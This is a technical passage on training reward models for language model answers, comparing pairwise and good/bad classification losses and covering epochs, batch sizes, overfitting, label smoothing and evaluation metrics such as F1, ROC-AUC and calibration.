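Following this argument, developers can label the winner of each comparison 1 and the loser 0, train any classifier on the separate answers, and use its logit as the reward. This logit estimates the log odds that an answer beats a random opponent. If the opponents come from the same prompt, a better answer always has a higher chance of winning, so the logits put that prompt's answers in the correct order, though the distances between them change. For example, suppose half the opponents have a Bradley-Terry reward of 0 and half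 have a reward of 2. An answer with a reward of 1 wins half its comparisons and gets a logit of 0. An answer with a reward of 3 wins 84% and gets a logit of 1.67. The two rewards differ by 2, but the logits differ by 1.67. Between prompts, even the order can change, because a mediocre answer often wins if its opponents are poor.

Sun and colleagues tested the method in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. They converted each answer into a fixed list of numbers and trained small neural networks or LightGBM, a decision-tree method, on those lists, rather than fine-tuning the language models as classifiers. A published reward model provided the annotations, to which they added errors. They then used each trained reward model to pick the best of 500 answers to a prompt, and scored the chosen answers with the published reward model.

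The classifiers generally chose better answers than the Bradley-Terry models. With 40,000 comparisons and error rates between 5% and 38%, the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers' choices worsened less as errors became more common. Human comparisons are probably wrong more than 10% of the time. If InstructGPT's contractors all erred independently and equally often, their 73% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 16%.

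These results are hard to reconcile with those of Han and colleagues, who found the Bradley-Terry loss best on human comparisons. The annotators, networks and tests all differed, so which loss works best may depend on the setting. Neither study trained its classifiers on answers that had been labelled individually. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on both answers from every comparison, so in the standard set-up each prompt again had equal numbers of 1s and 0s.

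Sun and colleagues also question whether comparisons should hold the prompt fixed. Two answers by the same language model to the same prompt are often similar in quality, and annotators make more mistakes when the difference is small. Under one set of assumptions, including normally distributed quality, annotators label only 67.5% of such pairs correctly, and increasing the variance of quality tenfold raises this to 84.3%. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. In the experiments, reward models trained on comparisons between prompts did better than those trained on comparisons within prompts, especially when the two answers to each prompt were of similar quality. Most of the advantage disappeared when they instead paired the best and worst of ten answers to each prompt.

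A reward model can compare a poem with an answer to a tax question by scoring both. A person would need a common standard to compare them, just as they would to label each one good or bad. Training on comparisons between responses to different prompts would also let the reward model reduce its training loss by judging the prompt again.

### What two levels discard

Good/bad labels don't rank good answers against each other, or bad answers against each other, so they can lose much of the information in finer grades. If annotators use five grades equally often, two random answers have different grades 80% of the time. If developers label the top two grades good and the other three bad, only 48% of random pairs have different labels, so 40% of the pairs that the grades ranked become ties.

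Reward models can learn about as well from ratings of single answers as from comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons for a dataset whose answers already had individual ratings, so that both kinds of training could be tested on the same texts. They then combined the two in a reward model with 70 billion parameters. It scored 94.1 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, and ranked above more than 140 other models in October 2024. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used the same data with a range of smaller language models. Models trained to predict the ratings did much better than Bradley-Terry models, which are trained on comparisons, though the gap was far smaller for the stronger language models. The preference data left out pairs in which annotators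 could not pick a better answer, so the two methods were not tested on perfectly equal terms.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect accurate ratings to produce good rankings. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that lowering the mean squared error on single-answer scores also lowers an upper bound on the error in pairwise preferences. Because this is only an upper bound, a model can have a large squared error and still rank answers perfectly, for example if it overrates every answer to a prompt by 2.

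Most other work on grades applies them to comparisons, with labels such as "slightly better". Liu, Pan and colleagues measured what is lost when such labels have only two levels in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024). They used a large reward model to compute the probability that one answer in each pair was better, then produced labels with different numbers of levels but the same average. If the probability was 0.8, the two-level label was 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The three-level label was 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 (a tie) with probability 0.4. They trained two small language models on each kind of label and tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench.

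| Labels in Liu and colleagues | Llama 1B, same dataset | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, same dataset | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On pairs like those in training, the number of levels made almost no difference. On RewardBench, a third level added more than three percentage points, and further levels added less. Most of the benefit would not have shown up in held-out accuracy on familiar data. However, the simulated labels had no bias, and human annotators may use "slightly better" inconsistently.

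The same idea works for single answers, because binary cross-entropy also accepts labels between 0 and 1. If two of three annotators call an answer good, developers can use a label of 0.67 instead of rounding it to 1. The gradient is still the predicted probability minus the label, so training pushes the prediction towards 0.67 and preserves the annotators' disagreement.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, worked with seven levels of preference assigned by people. Earlier methods set the distance between levels by hand. For Llama 2, for instance, Meta tried requiring a reward difference of 3 for "significantly better" and 2 for "better". Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the boundaries between levels together with the rewards, using ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. For a reward difference $s$ and boundaries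 $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \dots$, the probability of a level between two neighbouring boundaries is

$$\sigma(\zeta_k - s) - \sigma(\zeta_{k-1} - s)$$

With only two levels, the method has one boundary and reduces to ordinary binary classification. It would therefore extend a good/bad classifier to grades such as bad, acceptable and good with little change. Here $s$ would be the score of one answer, and training would learn two boundaries instead of one.

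On RewardBench, a model trained this way ranked 282 pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data. Its average error, measured as the reward difference in favour of the wrong answer, was 0.50, compared with 3.83. The smaller error may partly reflect a smaller scale of scores, since the method penalises large boundaries. Against other methods that use the grades, the best version had the highest average in seven of twelve combinations of benchmark, training data and language model.

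*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* combines comparisons with a label of good, normal or bad for each answer. Its reward model predicts a probability for each score from 1 to 9, and training steers bad answers towards 1 to 3, normal ones towards 4 to 6 and good ones towards 7 to 9. For a model with 32 billion parameters, adding the labels reduced the expected calibration error on RewardBench from 10.6% to 5.2%. In a test on role-playing conversations with a 7-billion-parameter model, the top-scoring answer was good 55.8% of the time with the labels, 54.1% without them and 51.2% with a Bradley-Terry model. On general benchmarks the labels helped in some cases and hurt in others, and the 32-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy fell from 91.3% to 88.9%. The researchers suspect the labels were at fault, because an AI system had assigned those for the general data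 with only simple manual correction.

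## How many epochs, and what batch size?

The number of updates in a training run depends on the size of the training set, the number of epochs and the batch size, which is the number of examples averaged into each update:

$$\text{updates} = \frac{\text{examples} \times \text{epochs}}{\text{batch size}}$$

With 1,488 labelled answers and three epochs, a batch size of 16 gives 279 weight updates. A batch size of 64 gives 72, or 69 if the software drops the last batch of each epoch, which contains only 16 answers. The smaller batch size therefore changes the weights about four times as often over the same number of epochs.

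The batch size in this formula is the total over all GPUs. In many training scripts, the batch size setting is per GPU, so a setting of 16 on four GPUs means a total of 64. Some scripts also add up the gradients of several batches before each update, which multiplies the total again. A developer who overlooks this may get 70 updates when expecting 280.

A run with very few updates can end before the classifier has learned much. Ouyang and colleagues trained all their models with Adam, a standard optimiser that changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the 23 updates in one epoch at batch size 64 move each weight of the scoring head by at most about 0.00023. If the head has 4,096 weights and the hidden state's values are around 1 in size, the logit changes by less than 1, even if every update pushes it in the same direction. With 279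 updates, it could change by about 11. This estimate is rough because the rest of the network changes too, but it suggests that a small training set may need several epochs or a higher learning rate.

### Batch size, learning rate and noise

Each batch is a small sample of the training set, so its average gradient differs from the average over the whole set by an amount called gradient noise. If the gradients of single examples have variance $\sigma^2$, the average over a batch of $B$ independent examples has variance $\sigma^2/B$. Increasing the batch size from 16 to 64 therefore halves the typical size of the noise, but it also reduces the number of updates per epoch to a quarter.

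The learning rate can compensate for this. Let $n$ be the number of examples, $E$ the number of epochs, $\eta$ the learning rate and $g$ the average gradient over a stretch of training in which it changes little. In plain gradient descent the run makes $nE/B$ updates, and these move the weights by a total of

$$\frac{nE}{B}\,\eta\, g = nE\,g\left(\frac{\eta}{B}\right)$$

The noise in the updates adds up to a variance of

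$$\frac{nE}{B}\cdot\eta^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{B} = nE\,\sigma^2\left(\frac{\eta}{B}\right)^2$$

With plain stochastic gradient descent, training depends on the learning rate and batch size roughly through their ratio, so a developer who quadruples the batch size can keep training roughly the same by quadrupling the learning rate. Adam needs a different rule because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. When the gradients are mostly noise, their size falls with the square root of the batch size, so the steps already grow with the batch. Quadrupling the batch size then requires only doubling the learning rate. Both rules of thumb fail at high learning rates, where training becomes unstable.

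The learning rate may not need to be very precise. Ouyang and colleagues found that changing it by up to 50% made little difference to their reward model, but changing the number of epochs made a large difference.

Batches with few good answers are especially noisy, because the scores rise or fall depending on how many good answers happen to be in the batch. Suppose 5% of the 1,488 answers are good. A batch of 16 then contains 0.8 good answers on average, and 44% of such batches contain none. Suppose the classifier also gives every answer a probability of 0.05, which is correct on average. The gradient for each logit is the predicted probability minus the label, so it averages 0.05 in a batch without good answers, which pushes all the scores down. In a batch with two good answers it averages −0.075, which pushes them up.

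The content of the update is just as erratic. In a batch with one good answer, that answer has a gradient of −0.95, while the other fifteen have gradients of 0.05 each, or 0.75 in total. If the good answer is long or about cooking, the update will raise the scores of long answers or answers about cooking. A batch of 64 has 3.2 good answers on average, and only 4% of such batches have none. Adam also helps, since it usually averages over roughly the last ten updates. Developers can reduce the variation further by giving every batch the same share of good answers. But the classifier still has only 74 good answers to learn from, whichever of these methods they use.

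### Why validation loss can rise while accuracy stays flat

A model overfits when further training improves its fit to the training set but does not improve its results on new answers, or makes them worse. Binary cross-entropy makes one form of overfitting almost inevitable. Once the classifier gives every good training answer a positive logit and every bad one a negative logit, doubling all the logits lowers the training loss. No finite logit minimises the loss, so the probabilities keep moving towards 0 and 1 with more epochs.

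On held-out answers the classifier still makes mistakes, and these become expensive. A good answer with a logit of −2 has a loss of 2.1. If its logit falls to −8, its loss rises to 8.0, although the classifier called it bad both times. Suppose eight of ten held-out answers are on the correct side of zero and two are on the wrong side:

| Size of every logit | Probability for the predicted label | Accuracy | Average loss |
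|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 80% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 80% | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 80% | 1.60 |

The loss is lowest when the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, which is 80% here. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number does not change their order, so ROC-AUC stays the same.

How much this matters depends on how the score is used. Best-of-N selection gives the same result as before. In reinforcement learning with a logit reward and a KL penalty, multiplying the reward by four changes the best policy in the same way as dividing the penalty's strength by four, so the policy can drift further from the starting model. If the reward is a probability, it saturates. A fixed threshold such as 0.9 admits many more wrong answers. Developers can undo a uniform increase with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant, chosen to minimise the loss on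 validation answers. For the last row of the table, this constant is about 5.8.

Overfitting can also damage the ranking of answers. If an annotator labelled a poor answer good by mistake, the classifier can lower its training loss by learning an accidental feature of that answer, which raises the scores of other poor answers that share it. When this happens often enough, accuracy and ROC-AUC on held-out answers fall, and temperature scaling cannot restore them.

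### Several answers to one prompt

Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model for one epoch, with a learning rate of 0.000009 that fell to a tenth of that value by the end. With more epochs, the model quickly overfitted and its validation loss clearly worsened. Each ranking of four to nine answers yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. In an earlier attempt, the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, and the model overfitted in a single epoch.

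The cause was repetition within each epoch. If a labeler ranks nine answers, each answer appears in eight comparisons. Shuffling usually puts these comparisons in different batches, so one epoch can use the same answer for eight separate updates, much like training on that answer for eight epochs.

To prevent this, Ouyang and colleagues treated all the comparisons from one prompt as a single batch element. Their batch size of 64 therefore means 64 prompts, with up to 2,304 comparisons. Each answer passed through the network once instead of up to eight times. They also divided the loss for each prompt by its number of comparisons. Otherwise, a prompt with nine answers would have counted six times as much as one with four. Validation accuracy and loss both improved greatly.

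With good and bad labels, each answer enters the loss only once per epoch, but prompts can still repeat. If a developer shuffles data like that of Cobbe and colleagues, which has 100 solutions to each problem, one epoch can include up to 100 updates that involve the same problem. This gives the classifier many chances to memorise how often solutions to that problem are correct. The closest equivalent of the pairwise method is to put all of a prompt's answers in the same batch, average their losses, and count the batch size in prompts. If a prompt has too many answers for one batch, the developer can sample a few at random in each epoch. Ouyang and colleagues tested only comparisons, so applying their result to good and bad labels is an inference.

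Grouping answers by prompt makes the batch gradient noisier if the total number of answers in a batch stays fixed. Answers to the same prompt tend to have similar gradients, so averaging them removes less noise than averaging independent ones. With $m$ answers per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between their gradients, the variance of the batch average is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as large as for independent answers. With 16 answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 5.5, so a batch of 64 answers is about as noisy as a batch of 12 independent ones. A developer who groups answers should therefore increase the total batch size.

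### What happens after the first epoch

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, published training curves for a pairwise reward model. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which contain about 170,000 comparisons, and kept 10% for validation. The batch size was 32 and the learning rate was 0.000005. Performance on the training and validation sets rose almost together in the first epoch. In later epochs, training performance kept rising, but validation performance stayed flat or fell slightly.

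Rewards also rose noticeably for both preferred and rejected answers around updates 5,000 and 10,000, near the ends of the first two epochs, while the difference between them hardly changed. The Bradley-Terry loss allows this because it depends only on the difference, but binary cross-entropy does not allow it. When a good/bad classifier's scores inflate, the scores of good and bad answers move apart.

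Wang and colleagues also observed this growing confidence. By about 10,000 updates, nearly all the predicted probabilities in their standard run were close to 0 or 1, for both training and validation pairs. Yet Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons in this data.

Such disagreement also makes the validation set less reliable. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the ten models on average preferred the answer that the annotator had rejected, even though they had trained on that label. They then compared ordinary training with versions that reversed or softened suspicious labels, using three validation sets: the original, a version relabelled by GPT-4, and the pairs on which the two sets of labels agreed. On the original set, ordinary training did best, peaking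 at about 4,500 updates and then declining. On the other two, its performance fluctuated, while the corrected versions were stable and better overall. If validation labels contain the same systematic errors as the training labels, a reward model that learns those errors will score better on them. GPT-4's labels have their own biases, but a small validation set with carefully checked labels would help detect when a model has learned such errors.

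A classifier may also be confident for a poor reason, such as an answer's length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) followed each training pair over several epochs on three datasets. For most pairs, the score difference stayed near zero, so the reward models learned little from them. Where the difference was large, the longer answer usually got the higher score, and most of the confident mistakes were pairs in which annotators had preferred the shorter answer. Training for more epochs does not necessarily help with the difficult pairs, and it may mostly make the model more confident in judgments based on length.

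A newer experiment casts doubt on the rule of stopping after one epoch. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to RewardBench, in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Malik and colleagues also trained their own pairwise reward models, varying the learning rate, number of epochs, starting model and preference data. They listed the best run for each of 18 combinations of starting model and data, and eight of those runs had lasted two epochs. They conclude that training for more than one epoch can sometimes help, and they found no inherent harm when they used such reward models to train policies.

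This is weaker evidence for a second epoch than it may seem, because about half of the best runs would have had two epochs by chance if the number of epochs made no difference and the researchers had tried one and two equally often. The result shows that a second epoch is often harmless. This is compatible with the worse validation loss that Ouyang and colleagues reported, because RewardBench 2 mostly measures whether the correct answer gets the highest score. Loss can triple without any effect on accuracy, as in the ten-answer example.

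The one-epoch rule also comes from training on fairly large datasets, where one epoch already gives hundreds or thousands of updates. Lee and colleagues likewise trained their verifier for one epoch.

| Training run | Training set | Batch size | Updates in one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 33,000 prompts | 64 prompts | about 520 |
| Wang and colleagues | 153,000 comparisons | 32 | about 4,800 |
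| Lee and colleagues | 84,098 answers | 16 | about 5,300 |
| Small example | 1,488 answers | 16 | 93 |
| Small example | 1,488 answers | 64 | about 23 |

A developer with 1,488 answers who copies the single epoch gets far fewer updates than any of these teams did. Even three epochs at a batch size of 16 give only 279 updates. But a large pretrained network can memorise 1,488 answers quickly, and each additional epoch makes this more likely. For a dataset of this size, it makes sense to try one, two and three epochs and compare the results on validation answers.

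### Rare comparisons and smoothed labels

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces overfitting to the way cross-entropy treats rare comparisons. Its simplest example has three possible answers, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first answer with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The 1,000 comparisons are enough to estimate the difference between the first two rewards well. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the third answer has a 27% chance of winning its single comparison. If it wins, the loss keeps falling however high the third answer's estimated reward rises. A policy trained on these estimates will choose the third answer, whose true reward is 0.

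They also prove a general version. For any number of comparisons above 500, there is a problem with three answers in which fully minimising the training loss has at least a 9% chance of producing an arbitrarily large loss on new comparisons.

Early stopping avoids this. Zhu and colleagues show that if all the rewards start equal, one step of gradient descent on the whole dataset makes each answer's reward proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, suppose the first answer beats the second 731 times out of 1,000 and loses its one comparison with the third. The three answers then have net wins of 461, −462 and 1. The first answer is still far ahead because the single surprising result has affected only one update.

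Good and bad labels have the same weakness. If a feature occurs in only one training answer, that answer's label can push the feature's weight towards infinity. However, the proof treats each answer as a separate entry in a table. A neural network shares its weights among all answers, so what it learns from common answers also limits its errors on rare ones. Zhu and colleagues add that bias in the preference data may contribute to the problem, along with random variation.

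Their remedy changes the labels as well as the weights. After each epoch, the algorithm replaces every label with a weighted average of the label and the current prediction:

$$y_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,y_t + \beta\,p_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the label in epoch $t$, $p_t$ is the probability predicted at the end of that epoch, and $\beta$, which is unrelated to the KL penalty, sets how fast the labels move. Zhu and colleagues used 0.7 in their language-model experiments. The same formula would work for good and bad labels. If an answer with a label of 1 has a predicted probability of 0.95, its new label is 0.965, almost unchanged. If the prediction is 0.1, the new label is 0.37, and the next epoch no longer pushes the classifier hard towards calling that answer good.

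With suitable settings, the reward model learns frequent comparisons before their labels change much, while the labels of rare comparisons move towards 0.5 before the model has learned them. Training must still stop at a reasonable time because, in the theoretical analysis, unlimited training would eventually make all the rewards equal.

Zhu and colleagues tested it with reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.00001. A larger reward model generated the labels, so the researchers knew the true reward. With ordinary training, the models began to overfit after one or two epochs on Anthropic's data. With smoothed labels, the test loss kept falling until it levelled off, and policies trained on those rewards improved for longer. Unlike human labels, the simulated labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the benefit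 may differ with real annotators.

A simpler alternative is label smoothing, which replaces 1 and 0 with fixed values such as 0.95 and 0.05. The loss for a training answer is lowest at a logit of 2.94 or −2.94, and moving the logit further from zero no longer reduces it. Wang and colleagues found smoothed labels particularly useful for the comparisons with the clearest preferences. With unsmoothed labels, the training loss on these comparisons fell rapidly towards zero while the validation loss rose.

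### Choosing a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Developers can save several, evaluate them on validation answers and keep the best. It's useful to do this more than once per epoch, since validation performance may peak partway through one. Zhu and colleagues evaluated and saved their reward models every 100 updates. In the small example, evaluating four times per epoch would mean evaluating every 23 updates at a batch size of 16, or every 6 at a batch size of 64.

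Comparisons between checkpoints have to account for the learning-rate schedule. Suppose a three-epoch run uses the schedule of Ouyang and colleagues, a cosine curve that ends at 10% of the initial learning rate. After the first epoch, the learning rate is still at 78% of its initial value, so that checkpoint has not had the small final updates that a one-epoch run would have had. If it is the best of the three, the developer should also try a separate one-epoch run.

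The best metric for stopping depends on how the system will use the reward:

- For best-of-N, the developer should stop on a measure of ranking among answers to the same prompt, such as the share of validation prompts for which the top-scoring answer is good. A rise in validation loss is harmless if this measure holds steady.
- For a probability reward, a fixed threshold or a vote weighted by probabilities, validation cross-entropy is the better choice, because it penalises wrong probabilities. Another option is to select a checkpoint by its ranking and then apply temperature scaling.
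- For reinforcement learning with logits, it is reasonable to find the checkpoints whose rankings are close to the best and take the one with the lowest loss among them. Confident mistakes are risky here, since the policy will move towards answers with unusually high scores.

Zhu and colleagues' results on a second dataset, of Reddit summaries, support using loss as well as accuracy to judge reward models for reinforcement learning. Ordinary training barely reduced test accuracy on this dataset, and its loss was only slightly worse than with smoothed labels, but the policies trained on the two reward models still differed significantly in true reward. A validation metric can also be a poor guide if it measures something too different from the intended use. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written answers, validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but training for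 16 epochs improved both reward model scores and human ratings. They therefore selected the fine-tuned models by reward model score rather than validation loss.

F1 and accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 are usually poor criteria for deciding when to stop training a reward model. If all the logits shift by the same amount between two checkpoints, both measures can change even though the ranking stays the same. Both also change in steps, which are large on small validation sets. With 200 validation answers, one answer changes accuracy by half a percentage point, and the standard error of an accuracy of 80% is about 2.8 points. Cross-entropy and ROC-AUC use more of the information in the scores, but they are also noisy on small sets.

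Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured accuracy also tends to overstate its accuracy. If ten equally good checkpoints had independent errors, the highest measured accuracy would exceed their true accuracy by about 1.5 standard errors on average, or 4 percentage points in this example. The real effect is smaller, though not zero, because all the checkpoints are scored on the same answers and tend to make similar mistakes. Zhu and colleagues therefore chose checkpoints on a validation set and reported results on a separate test set.

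## What do accuracy, F1 and ROC-AUC measure?

Accuracy, F1 and ROC-AUC all compare a classifier's scores with the labels of held-out answers. Accuracy and F1 need a threshold to convert each score into a label of "good" or "bad". ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold. The same classifier can therefore have an excellent result on one measure and a mediocre result on another. Accuracy and F1 also depend on the share of good answers in the test set.

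### Four outcomes at a threshold

Suppose a developer has 1,000 held-out answers, 100 good and 900 bad, and accepts every answer that a classifier gives a probability of at least 0.5 of being good. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also counts a score exactly at the threshold as accepted. The classifier accepts 60 of the good answers and 45 of the bad ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
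|---|---|---|
| 100 good answers | 60 true positives (TP) | 40 false negatives (FN) |
| 900 bad answers | 45 false positives (FP) | 855 true negatives (TN) |

The true positive rate is the share of good answers that the classifier accepts, here 60/100 or 0.60. The false positive rate is the share of bad answers that it accepts, here 45/900 or 0.05. The true negative rate is one minus the false positive rate, or 0.95. Medical researchers call the true positive rate sensitivity and the true negative rate specificity.

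Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the labels:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN} = \frac{915}{1000} = 0.915$$

This sounds good until one compares it with a classifier that rejects everything, which gets 0.90 without reading a single answer.

*RewardBench: Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) defines accuracy differently, as the share of pairs ranked correctly. This measure involves no threshold, and random scores get 50%.

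Precision is the share of accepted answers that are good, here 60/105 or 0.571. Recall is another name for the true positive rate. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = \frac{120}{205} = 0.585$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, F1 is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55. The F1 formula does not include true negatives. If the developer added 10,000 obviously bad answers and the classifier rejected every one, accuracy would rise to 0.992 but F1 would stay at 0.585.

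### The same classifier on a balanced test set

Now suppose the test set has 500 good and 500 bad answers, and the classifier accepts the same share of each as before. It accepts 300 good answers and 25 bad ones.

| | 100 good, 900 bad | 500 good, 500 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.915 | 0.775 |
| Accuracy when rejecting everything | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| Precision | 0.571 | 0.923 |
| Recall | 0.600 | 0.600 |
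| F1 | 0.585 | 0.727 |
| F1 when accepting everything | 0.182 | 0.667 |
| F1 with "bad" as the positive class | 0.953 | 0.809 |

Accuracy falls and F1 rises, although the classifier has not changed. The change in precision has the largest practical consequences. A developer who tests on balanced data may expect 92% of accepted answers to be good. If only 10% of all answers are good in deployment, only 57% of the accepted answers will be good.

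F1 also depends on which class the developer treats as positive. On the first test set it is 0.585 for good answers and 0.953 for bad ones, so an F1 is hard to interpret unless the positive class is named. F1 also has no fixed baseline. Accepting every answer gives an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the prevalence of the positive class. On balanced data this is 0.667, so an F1 of 0.727 is only slightly better.

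Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, avoids these problems. It is 0.775 on both test sets. Any classifier that gives every answer the same verdict gets 0.5. *SummaC* (2021), a benchmark for detecting summaries that contradict their source, uses it as its main measure for this reason, and ROC-AUC as its second. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for evaluating language models that judge other models' answers, and relates it to Youden's J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate), which is 0.55 in the example.

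J has a direct use when a developer compares two policies by the share of their answers that a classifier accepts. That share is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi) = \text{FPR} + J\,\pi$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If one policy gives good answers 10% of the time and another 20%, the classifier accepts 10.5% and 16% of their answers. The measured improvement is 5.5 percentage points instead of 10, because J is 0.55. This assumes that both rates are the same for the two policies, which may fail if one of them trained against the classifier.

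The best threshold also differs between measures. With calibrated probabilities, accuracy is highest at a threshold of 0.5. F1 equals $2\,TP$ divided by the number of accepted answers plus the number of good ones. Accepting one more answer with probability $p$ of being good adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises whenever $p$ is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.585, accepting an answer with a 30% chance of being good improves F1, even though the answer is probably bad.

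### The ROC curve and its area

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots a classifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. As the threshold falls from above the highest score to below the lowest, the classifier accepts more answers, and both rates rise from 0 to 1. The curve's slope is the increase in the true positive rate divided by the increase in the false positive rate.

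For example, suppose a model gives five answers scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and only those with 0.9 and 0.7 are good. A threshold of 0.9 accepts one of the two good answers and no bad ones, so the ROC curve goes straight up to a true positive rate of 1/2. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 also accepts one of the three bad answers, which moves the curve right to a false positive rate of 1/3. At 0.7 the true positive rate rises to 1, and after that the curve only moves right. The area under it is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6.

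The same number comes from comparing answers directly. There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of a good and a bad answer. The good answer with 0.9 beats all three bad ones, and the one with 0.7 beats two, which makes five wins out of six. In general,

$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \frac{1}{n_G\, n_B}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \psi(s_i, s_j)$$

where $n_G$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of good and bad answers, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the scores of a good and a bad answer, and $\psi$ is 1 if the good one scores higher, 1/2 for a tie and 0 otherwise. *Machine Learning Classifiers Do Not Improve the Prediction of Academic Risk* (2018) attributes to Bamber (1975) the proof that this average equals the area. ROC-AUC is thus the chance that a random good answer outscores a random bad one. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

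The curve is the same for both test sets in the running example because each rate uses only one class of answers. This holds as long as each class has the same kind of answers in both sets. If the extra bad answers are gibberish, they are easier to reject, and ROC-AUC goes up.

Results at a single threshold only loosely constrain the area under the ROC curve. The running example gives one point on the curve, with a false positive rate of 0.05 and a true positive rate of 0.60. The area could be anywhere between 0.57 and 0.98, depending on how the scores are ordered on either side of the threshold. If the logits of good and bad answers follow two normal distributions with equal spread, the area is 0.91. So a reward model can have a ROC-AUC of 0.91 and a precision of 57% at this threshold.

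### What a good ranking leaves out

Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores does not change the ROC curve, which *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) lists as one of the curve's advantages. ROC-AUC therefore does not measure whether the predicted probabilities are correct.

To check calibration, a developer sorts the held-out answers into bins by predicted probability, then compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of answers that are good. A reliability diagram plots the share of good answers against the average prediction, and a calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error averages the gaps between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If a bin holds 50 of 1,000 answers, with an average prediction of 0.85, and 30 of the 50 are good, the gap is 0.25 and the bin adds 0.0125 to the error.

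Cross-entropy and the Brier score (the average squared difference between the probability and the label) depend on both calibration and ranking. The table gives results for three artificial classifiers on the test set with 100 good and 900 bad answers, at a threshold of 0.5. The first is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank good answers above bad ones.

| Predicted probabilities | Accuracy | F1 | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy | Brier score |
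|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 for every answer | 0.90 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.090 |
| 0.02 for good, 0.01 for bad | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.096 |
| 0.51 for good, 0.49 for bad | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.673 | 0.240 |

The second classifier ranks perfectly, but its accuracy and F1 are as low as if it had learned nothing, because no score reaches 0.5. The third has perfect accuracy, F1 and ROC-AUC, but the worst cross-entropy and Brier score of the three. It gives bad answers a 49% chance of being good. The second and third classifiers are equally good for best-of-N selection. If their probabilities are used as rewards, the policy gets almost the same reward for a good answer as for a bad one, unless the algorithm rescales the rewards.

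Calibration matters in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* because the system uses the verifier's probabilities to decide when to stop. A language model writes many solutions to a problem in parallel, and the system extracts a provisional answer each time a solution reaches a marker such as "Wait". All generation stops once the verifier scores one of these answers above a threshold, so an overconfident verifier stops it too early and an underconfident one wastes time. The paper's verifier, which evaluates all the candidates together, matched the baseline verifiers' best accuracy in less than half the time.

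In addition to reporting Brier scores, the paper plots reliability diagrams for the highest-scoring of 64 answers. This is useful because a classifier can be calibrated on average and still be overconfident about the answers it ranks first.

### ROC-AUC computed from 0/1 predictions

A common programming error is to compute ROC-AUC from the classifier's 0/1 verdicts instead of its scores. A good answer then ranks above a bad one only if the classifier accepts the good one and rejects the bad one, which happens in 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% of pairs in the running example. In another 41%, both answers get the same verdict, and these ties count half. The result is 0.57 + 0.205 = 0.775, which equals the balanced accuracy. With the normally distributed logits assumed above, the correct ROC-AUC would be 0.91.

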